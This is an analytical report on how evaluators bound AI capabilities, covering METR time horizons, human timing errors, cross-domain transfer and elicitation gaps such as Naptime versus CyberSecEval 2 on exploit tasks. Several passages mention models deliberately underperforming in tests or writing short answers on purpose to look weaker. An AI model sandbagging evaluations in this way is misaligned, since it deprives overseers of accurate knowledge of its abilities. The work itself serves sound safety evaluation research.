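Leaving out the public tasks changed Opus 4.6's estimate more than using any alternative curve did. Descriptions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are available online, so a model might have seen them in training. With only the private tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, 40% below the original figure. For most other models, the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%.

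Nearly all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of them, and from 25–50% to 86–100% on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other program and model optimisation tasks, so the successes may be genuine. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how far a few long tasks can move an estimate.

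A bootstrap can imitate this kind of luck by leaving out some task families and repeating others, but it can't add a kind of task that the pool lacks. In METR's January revision, new tasks in the pool raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but the two suites shared most of their tasks.

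The choice of tasks may also introduce a bias. In a METR post on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors explained that METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but may be able to do within one or two years. The author also acknowledged that the suite does not represent a well-defined population of tasks. Without a definition, nobody can say which tasks an upper limit covers.

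The scaffold is another fixed choice. METR moved its evaluations from one software system to another in January and compared the two on the old tasks. Two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old system. GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old system to 6.0 minutes on the new one. The differences between the systems were much smaller on the enlarged suite.

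### How long a task takes a person

The time horizon can be no more accurate than the human task times used to calculate it. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates. In its March study, METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

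Random errors of this size tend to inflate the highest recorded task lengths, since overestimating a task's length can put it at the top of the list. This makes the horizons of the most capable models look too long. As a rough check, METR capped every task at eight hours, which reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

A second check used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). METR added random noise to the human times, measured how much the horizon changed as the noise increased, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, the result was 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. With only the private tasks, it was 5 hours 20 minutes.

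These corrections are very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the horizon changed by anywhere from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR could not rule out a true correction of any size between zero and 60%.

Other changes to the human times would make horizons longer. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone works on a task for ten hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but that calculation assumes that errors partly cancel out over many tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people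 would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an upper limit of 60 hours could be anywhere from 26 to 138 hours.

Some of the disagreement is about whose time to measure. METR's contractors are skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, but they lack the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who has that knowledge. The best engineers would be faster still, according to the METR post on limitations, while using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the average time by about 25%. An upper limit in human hours has to specify which humans, and a limit for contractors new to a project should not be read as one for its regular staff.

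### Objections to reading the graph as a forecast

Far more people have seen METR's graph of horizons against release dates than its intervals. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople share the graph on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both the graph and forecasts built on it greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He writes that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

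METR agrees with part of this criticism. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to check. The original paper found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. The METR post adds that developers train models extensively on problems with automatic scoring, which makes it hard to write an automatically scored test that doesn't overestimate their performance in real work.

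If models always did worse on real work than on METR's tasks, an upper limit from the suite would still be valid for real work, though too high. That pattern may not hold everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly reflect hours of work, so task length may be a poor guide to difficulty even within software. The post could not explain the result. Horizons outside software can differ by orders of magnitude.

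A very long horizon may not have a definite meaning. Most projects that take people months involve collaboration, but METR's suite has no tasks in which the AI system works with a person over many exchanges. It would be unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular advice from a manager.

High reliability is also hard to measure. The post estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths to find the length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. The zero-success formula also gives about 300 when applied to failures. Fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be faulty, because otherwise even a perfect model would appear to miss the target.

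The original study was mainly meant to measure how fast horizons were growing, not to set an upper limit, and many of the errors above affect growth much less than they affect a single estimate. If every human time is double its true value, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors that grow with task length do not cancel in this way. For example, more skilled people may have tended to attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test with the published data.

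### The cost of longer tasks

In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's graph might soon be obsolete. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but longer tasks require more human work.

Suppose an evaluator wants fifty tasks of 32 hours each, slightly longer than anything in the current suite. If the tasks are independent, a success rate near one half would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Two successful human attempts at each task would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person, not counting failed attempts or the time needed to write and check the tasks. The attempts also require skilled people with most of a week free at a time, and few problems of that length are fully self-contained.

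The resulting tasks would soon be too short. If horizons double every four months, new models would go from a 12-hour horizon to a 32-hour horizon in less than six months. The evaluator would need tasks twice as long every four months, and the same number of human attempts would take twice as many hours. Estimating task lengths instead of measuring them takes much less work, and METR already does this for most of its long tasks. But an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of four could put a 32-hour task anywhere between eight and 128 hours.

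METR has also tried writing new tasks with other organisations. It worked with the research institute Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a suite in which models recreate existing software. Models had partly saturated MirrorCode before it was finished, and its tasks were less representative than those already in METR's suite.

In November 2026, METR released a new version of its measurements. The update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents evidence from public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The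 Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about one working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The earlier suite's upper limit for Opus 4.6 was about 60 hours, longer than a working week of about 40 hours. The suite therefore could not rule out that Opus 4.6 already had a longer horizon than the one METR reported nine months later for a far more capable model. The two figures come from different task sets and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest how much of the earlier interval's width was due to the shortage of long tasks.

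The update also included more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

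## Whether results on software tasks bound other domains

METR's suite covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, but a developer also has to judge skills outside those fields. An upper limit from the suite would extend to those skills if models were strongest in software, or if their horizons in other domains stayed within a known distance of their software horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study of nine benchmarks, provides evidence on both.

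### Horizons from published scores

METR mostly relied on existing results, choosing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and allowed some estimate of how long the tasks take people. It then fitted the same logistic curve it had used for its software tasks, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

When METR had scores for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, it could estimate both the horizon and the slope of the curve. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models on it had a slope below 0.25, because it considered the link between the time a task takes humans and model success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. This figure implies that slopes in this study are per doubling, so a slope of 0.6 here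 corresponds to about 0.87 in the earlier formula, which uses natural logarithms.

Most benchmarks publish only a total score, and many combinations of horizon and slope produce the same total. For these benchmarks, METR assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average on its software suite, and searched for the horizon that reproduced the total. The estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope when the score is far from 50%. If every task in a benchmark takes a person 10 minutes and a model solves 90% of them, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of just over two hours. A slope of 1.2 would give 36 minutes, and a slope of 0.3 would give 27 hours.

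METR checked the shortcut on benchmarks where it knew the slopes. On its own suite, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope was much steeper than 0.6, and the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

Many of the estimates of how long humans take were also rough. For MATH, a set of competition problems, one researcher timed himself on 28 questions. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice for job interviews. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy, and it puts more trust in the overall pattern across benchmarks.

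### Levels and growth rates in early 2025

| Domain | Longest 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not directly comparable | about 20 months |
| Video understanding | no usable relation to length | none |

METR's own suite was in the middle of the first group, and some of the other benchmarks had longer horizons, so the software horizon was not an upper limit even within this study.

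The computer-use benchmarks test whether a model can operate a desktop or a website. In one of them, OSWorld, the model works from images of the screen. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. A low score caused by poor clicking is a poor basis for an upper bound, because better clicking could let the model use planning ability it already has. Poor clicking may not explain the equally low results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure instead of an image.

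These levels are for models available in March 2025, when the longest computer-use horizon was about two minutes, so they are too old to use as limits in late 2026. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the leading group and growing at a similar rate. If its horizon doubled every four to six months, it would reach 23 to 76 minutes by December 2026. This range is projected from the old trend and has not been checked against current models.

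For self-driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. It used crowdsourced records of Tesla's system and acknowledged that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead. The slow growth in the table therefore applies only to Tesla's system and may not reflect what AI can do on the road.

Time horizons are not useful for video understanding, because success depends only weakly on video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that long irrelevant stretches might be hiding the effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions labelled with the length of the relevant segments. It still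 found no clear relation between length and success. People can also skip through a long video to find an answer, so the video's length is a poor measure of how long the question takes them.

### A domain that outran its trend

A domain's growth rate can change quickly too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates horizons on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

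Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year if they double every eight months, and 5.9-fold if they double every 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. That range measures how much the fitted trend depends on individual past models, but it doesn't limit how far the next model can depart from the trend.

The tests were also becoming too easy. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that models process). AISI keeps the limit because without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but it also lowers their scores, so the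 resulting horizon is not an upper bound on what a model could do for an attacker with a larger token budget.

AISI later built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An upper bound based on Sol's failures would not have held for its successors.

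AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the models' ability in this simulation, where better scaffolding or a larger budget might have improved the results. It is less clear that the results are a floor for attacks on real organisations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the models: AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

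### A limit for a domain nobody has tested

Wu and colleagues' chi-squared radius is not useful for an untested domain that shares no items with the tested ones. An evaluator can still compute a limit for such a domain by assuming that horizons vary across domains in a regular way.

Suppose an evaluator has measured one model's 50% horizon in five domains. The base-10 logarithms of the horizons, in minutes, have a mean of 2, which corresponds to 100 minutes, and a standard deviation of 0.8, which corresponds to a factor of 6.3. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution and the untested domain is another random draw from it, the one-sided 95% prediction limit is

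mean + t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of tested domains, s is their standard deviation and t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The t distribution allows for the fact that a few domains give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 1 under the square root represents the new domain's own variation, and the 1/n represents the error in the estimated mean. For five domains, the limit is

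2 + 2.13 × 0.8 × √1.2 = 3.87,

or about 7,400 minutes, which is 123 hours. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of domains if the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

| Tested domains | 95% limit for one untested domain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 830 hours |
| 5 | 123 hours |
| 10 | 58 hours |
| 20 | 44 hours |
| Unlimited | 35 hours |

Even with results from unlimited domains, the limit for an untested domain is about 20 times the typical horizon, because that domain could be one of the model's stronger ones.

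Running more tasks in the same five domains would barely lower the limit. If the evaluator knows each horizon to within a factor of two in either direction, which is the typical sampling error in METR's suite, that error accounts for less than 4% of the variance between the measured horizons. Removing it would reduce the standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.79 and the limit by 9 hours, from 123 to 114. Testing fifteen more domains would reduce the limit by 79 hours.

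The 123-hour limit covers one untested domain, but a release decision usually depends on the worst of many. To cover ten untested domains, the evaluator can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them and use the 99.5th percentile of the t distribution. With five tested domains, the limit rises to about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work. With twenty tested domains, it is about 370 hours.

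### When the new domain is not a random draw

The calculation also assumes that horizons spread evenly above and below the mean on a logarithmic scale. METR's results look more like a cluster with one group far below it. If four domains had horizons of 3 hours 48 minutes and a fifth had a horizon of just under four minutes, the mean and standard deviation would be the same as in the example, so the upper limit would also be 123 hours. Most of the spread would come from the model's weakness in the fifth domain, so that weakness would raise the upper limit for an untested domain.

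Large departures also occur in the other direction. METR points out that computers became superhuman at chess in 1997 but did not master Go until 2016, although both are board games. It also cites researcher Tamay Besiroglu's observation that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years. In the example, a horizon of one working year would be almost four standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would produce a horizon that long in only about one domain in 17,000, so a single chess-like skill would be strong evidence against the assumed distribution. Chess engines are specialised programs, but a developer can also train a general model intensively on one skill.

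Evaluators also don't pick their domains at random. METR suspects that researchers tend to write benchmarks for tasks that are easy to grade and for domains where they expect progress soon. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the nine benchmarks leave out most of the skills these jobs require. If models are worse at this kind of work, the limit overestimates their ability to do it, which is safer than underestimating it.

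Dangerous domains are harder to bound from software results. Evaluators often worry about a domain because they have a specific reason to think models will be good at it, so the domains they choose often come from the upper part of the distribution of model capability. Network intrusion resembles programming in that a computer can check whether an attack worked, so a developer can train a model on many automatically scored attempts. Training for defensive security may improve the same skills. Other dangerous work, such as growing a pathogen, requires slow and expensive laboratory steps, so models' horizon on it could be well below their horizon on software. But evaluators rarely test such work directly, and a low score on a proxy task may come from a refusal or a missing tool.

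An evaluator could widen the assumed distribution to allow for these differences, but results from five ordinary domains don't show how much wider it should be. To estimate that, the evaluator would need results from dangerous domains, or evidence of how performance in one domain relates to performance in another.

### Transfer from one domain to another

Two papers from October 2026 tried to measure such relations. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) was mainly about what evaluators can still learn from a test that models have saturated. When two models both solve an easy problem, the way they solve it might show which would do better on a harder one. The researchers tested this on past models, using those released in one half-year as references to predict the abilities of those released in the next.

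In each domain, they counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They set aside the remaining, harder items to measure each model's true ability with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates abilities and item difficulties together. A judge, which was another language model, then read two transcripts (full records of how two models solved the same saturated item) and judged which came from the more capable model. Both solutions were always correct, so the judge had to rely on how the models had worked.

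Comparisons between reference models of known ability showed how strongly the judge's choices depended on the difference in ability. If θ_r is the ability of reference model r, ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers the new model to r, and k is the judge's sensitivity, the estimated ability of the new model is

θ = θ_r + ℓ/k.

The researchers averaged these estimates over references and benchmarks, giving more weight to the more precise ones and pulling the result towards the references' mean. In the main test, the new models were 16 open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026, including gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. The mean squared error over four domains was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of its predecessors.

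In the transfer experiment, the judge read transcripts from one domain, and the researchers calibrated its choices against the reference models' abilities in another. The table gives the squared error for predicting ability in coding and cybersecurity, both agentic domains, where a model works through many steps with tools.

| Transcripts the judge read | Error for coding | Error for cybersecurity |
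|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| The other agentic domain | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Science | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| None (average of earlier models) | 2.14 | 1.39 |

Coding transcripts predicted cybersecurity ability, and cybersecurity transcripts predicted coding ability, far better than the baseline did. Both also predicted mathematics and science ability about as well as transcripts from those subjects did. Mathematics and science transcripts did not predict coding or cybersecurity ability significantly better than the baseline, and using mathematics transcripts to predict coding ability produced a larger error than using no transcripts. These results give some support for estimating cybersecurity ability from software tests, but none for estimating it from purely question-and-answer tests.

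Each prediction is a best estimate, so the true ability can exceed it. The researchers gave each prediction a Student's t distribution, scaled by the method's errors on the reference models. They used these distributions to compare prediction methods, but an evaluator could use the 95th percentile as an upper limit. With eight reference models and errors as large as those in the main mathematics test, this limit would be about 1.2 units above the estimate.

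A margin of that size would have failed when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For the study's five reasoning models from early 2025, predictions based on late-2024 models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low in mathematics. Hiding the reasoning from the judge cut the squared error from 6.20 to 3.37, still far above the 0.24 for three models of the same period without such reasoning. The margin is reliable only if the method's errors on a new model resemble its errors on the reference models. That is least safe to assume for a new kind of model, for which an upper limit matters most.

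The judges also responded to how a solution looked. In one example, a judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer to a physics question because it contained a full derivation, and missed a mistake in it. A capable model that gave short answers, by habit or on purpose, could therefore look weaker than it is. Reading more transcripts does not necessarily correct this bias. In at least one case, the judge's predictions got worse as it read more.

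### Filling in the missing domains

The other paper, *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026), comes from SinapisAI, a company that wants to choose the best model for each request without testing every model on everything. A neural network learns how scores in different domains relate from an incomplete table of past models' scores. The evaluator then tests a new model in a few domains, and the network predicts the model's scores in the rest.

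The experiment used 35 models and 32 domains, which the researchers formed by grouping questions that models answered in similar ways. They hid between 20% and 80% of the past scores, fitted the network to 30 models, and tested it on the other five. The mean error in the untested domains was 16.8 percentage points when each new model had scores from one domain, and 14.7 points when it had scores from eight.

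Predicting that the new model would match the average past score in each domain gave an error of 16.0 points, so testing a quarter of the domains reduced the error by only 1.3 points. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had used all 35 models, including the five test models, to form the domains.

*Toward Collective Model Intelligence* describes how an evaluator could use calibrated uncertainties to decide what to test next, but the methods in its experiments produce only point scores. As a rough estimate, if the errors were normally distributed around zero, a mean absolute error of 14.7 points would imply a standard deviation of 18.5 points and a one-sided 95% upper limit about 30 points above the prediction. A predicted success rate of 20% would then have an upper limit of about 50%. The real margin might need to be larger, since five test models are too few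 to show how large the rare errors can be.

Both methods also need earlier models' results in the domain they predict. SinapisAI's network needs past scores there, and the transcript method needs the reference models' measured abilities. Neither can estimate capability in a domain where nobody has tested a model.

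## Scores that rose when the same model was tested again

An upper bound on a model's capability can be too low even for the tasks an evaluator has tested that model on. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, included small programs with a buffer overflow, a fault that lets an oversized input overwrite nearby memory. A model had to write an input that exploited the fault. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored an average of 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

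A few months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, gave the same model the same tests inside a system called Naptime. The model scored 0.71 with one attempt per program and 1.00 with ten.

### What changed between the two tests

Meta's test showed the model the whole program and required it to reply with only its answer. Naptime let the model reason at length, explore the code, run calculations, watch the program run and correct near misses. It also checked every proposed solution automatically, so a model could make several independent attempts and keep any that worked.

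Glazunov and Brand first repeated the original test, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 instead of the 0.05 reported earlier. The table compares the scores they measured with both approaches.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
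| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

With the original prompt, no model fully solved any program, even in 20 attempts. Every success was partial, and a model could earn half a point just by producing an input of the right length. An evaluator who applied the zero-success formula to full solutions would have calculated an upper limit that was correct for that prompt but far too low for the same model with better tools.

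The gain also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved, probably because smaller models struggle to use several tools in sequence. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

In a second group of tests, the model had to make a program crash by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in the original paper to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. Some of this gain came from a tool that detects crashes more reliably, which alone doubled the score for one attempt with the original prompt, to 0.32. Some programs also had an easy crash that Meta had not intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 over 20 attempts with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime.

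The score was 0.32 after 10 attempts and still 0.32 after 20. This plateau showed only that more attempts with that prompt would not help, though an evaluator might have mistaken it for the model's limit.

Glazunov and Brand caution that these were isolated puzzles, each with a fault that the model could always reach. Much of real security research is finding the right place to look in a large system. Later in 2024, however, a successor to Naptime built around Gemini 1.5 Pro found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program (Willison, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*).

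### How large a safety margin should be

Evaluators can allow for later improvements by keeping a safety margin between the score they measure and the score they consider dangerous. In March 2024, METR published a rough estimate of how much a score might rise with further work. It ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming, system administration and difficult science questions.

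The base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30% with the same simple scaffold. This gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then raised the success rate to 38% by improving the scaffold with more tools, better prompts and a reward model. This second model was trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step.

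The last two figures each have a margin of error of six points, and the difference between them is not statistically significant. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR did not recommend a safety margin based on its results, but an evaluator who wants an upper bound should use the top of that range. If a developer measures 30% with the simple scaffold and regards 40% as dangerous, the model would pass with a margin of eight points but not with one of 16.

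METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to greatly improve a model already competently trained as an agent. The Naptime result seems to conflict with this because the two studies had very different starting points. Even METR's simplest scaffold let the model run commands and see the output, while the original CyberSecEval 2 test did not let the model explain its reasoning. A margin based on METR's eight-point gain would have been far too small for a test with such weak elicitation.

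The true gains may also have been larger than METR measured. It tried only some of the known techniques and could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service. The tasks did not focus on dangerous skills, which may have more room for improvement because OpenAI has done less to optimise them. But METR chose tasks that were the right difficulty to separate these particular agents, which may have exaggerated the differences between them.

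### Which failures to count

METR's guidelines for elicitation try to estimate what a model could do after moderate further work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. They divide failures into three groups:

- **Spurious failures**, such as refusals, formatting mistakes and software crashes, have easy fixes that work on almost any task. The evaluator fixes them and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success.
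- **Real failures**, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them on a separate set of practice tasks, but lets them stand in the final test.
- **Trade-offs** have a fix that would cause problems elsewhere. For example, a model might check each step so carefully that it runs out of time. The evaluator can treat these as spurious, or work on them in practice and let any that remain stand.

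Practice can end once the evaluator has dealt with the five main causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing. The evaluator then declares that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically and that the safety margin is large enough. Ideally, a second team would test the first claim by trying to raise the score. Project Naptime was in effect such a test, and it showed that the original score was too low.

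Counting a refusal as a success is a cautious choice for an upper bound, because it assumes the model could have done the task. Counting real failures as failures is riskier, because it relies on the evaluator's judgement that nobody will find a fix soon. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

### Whether elicitation can ever be complete

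Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. They reason that an evaluation shows only what a model does under the methods an evaluator tries. Further training, better scaffolding or a new way of interacting with the model might turn a failure into a success, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model's best performance. Naptime is one of their main examples.

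They also point out that a model can learn from material in its prompt. Suppose a dangerous task has five steps and a model narrowly fails each one when tested separately. It might still complete the task if a user supplied documents that helped it with those steps. Testing the steps one by one would then make the model look safer than it is.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people. To bound that risk, an evaluator needs to find everything attackers could get a model to do, rather than everything it could ever do. They think this is possible in principle, but that current evaluations very probably fall short. They see no comparable solution for a model that pursues its own aims, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered, or deliberately underperform in the test.

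The Naptime results support their premise, since the model's scores had clearly plateaued well below what it could do. But their conclusion is about an upper bound that must hold against every method anyone might invent. Many release decisions need a narrower bound, on what a certain group of people could achieve over a certain period.

### A test team in place of the attackers

Redwood Research's method of replacing users with stand-ins, described earlier, aims at this narrower bound. The test team only has to do as well as the people it stands in for and doesn't have to elicit the model's best possible performance. If outside researchers publish a better technique, both lone attackers and the test team can use it.

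The method works only for a fixed deployment, so it depends on regular retesting, which UK AISI also considers essential for tracking capabilities over time. A developer that retests every three months needs a margin for only three months of new techniques, as long as it can restrict the model when the score rises.

Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators may need advantages that attackers lack. For example, evaluators could use a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, or fine-tune the model for the dangerous skill. They lose these advantages if attackers get a copy of the model's weights, the numerical values that define it, because attackers can then do the same.

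For the same reason, a test team is a poor stand-in for attackers once a model's weights are openly released. The safety margin then has to cover all later improvements in technique, because the developer could not recall the copies even if retesting revealed a danger. The same is true if the weights are stolen, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. It is also hard to check whether a test team is as capable as a state's attackers, because information about the attackers' abilities is secret.

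Redwood Research distinguishes between limiting what people can get out of a model and limiting what the model itself might do as an adversary when something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour. A larger or more skilled test team does not solve the second problem. The developer could train the model to do its best at the dangerous task, but people must be able to demonstrate or recognise good performance, which becomes difficult when the model is better at the task than they are.

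Training may also fail to elicit some abilities. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that learns continuously as it works. Training on tasks that last only days might give it the ability to learn over a month, even if developers have no practical way to train it on month-long tasks. An evaluator could then fail to elicit an ability that appears in long use.

### Limits stated as probabilities

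Some evaluators accept that no test can guarantee what a model will be unable to do with future techniques, but think they can set probabilistic limits. They would measure how performance rises with the money, labour and computing power spent on elicitation, and extend the trend to a larger effort. This might give a range for what a motivated group could achieve four years from now with $1 million. If the 95% upper limit crossed an agreed threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous.

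Evaluators could also check such forecasts against what later teams achieve, and widen the ranges if too many results fall outside them. Critics doubt that this would be much more than expert judgement about trends. If elicitation turned out not to follow regular trends, that would be a reason to develop AI more cautiously.

Evaluators have measured how a model's token budget affects its score. In METR's 2024 study, the agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but more recent models can use far more. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, models solved about 8% of the cybersecurity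 tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens increased success rates by about 25%.

A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks most, because models run out of tokens on those first. UK AISI gives the example of a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Failures at a smaller budget would have been weak evidence of whether the models had the skill.

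A forecast that extends a trend in scores cannot account for a new kind of tool. With the original CyberSecEval 2 prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 with one attempt to 0.12 with ten and 0.20 with twenty. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50, because that approach produced only partial solutions. That may well have been a good forecast for the original prompt, but GPT-4 Turbo had already scored 1.00 with Naptime.

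### Making elicitation systematic

Evaluators who cannot prove that elicitation is complete can at least show what they tried. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute developed because its teams' methods were inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks.

The first is scientific rigour. Researchers establish a baseline for measuring improvements, decide what type of analysis to do and run a small pilot study. They also keep information about the test tasks out of the material they use to improve the model's performance.

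The second aim is for researchers to share what they learn. They use a common format and report both the techniques that worked and those that did not, so that other teams do not repeat the effort. The third is what UK AISI calls craftsmanship, which means finding and fixing obvious failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly and trying the prompting techniques that might help. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, not fixed rules.

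The protocol also lets evaluators estimate what different attackers could achieve. Attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A novice might manage only simple prompts, while a well-funded group could run several copies of a model that criticise one another's work. An evaluator could therefore set a separate upper bound for each type of attacker.

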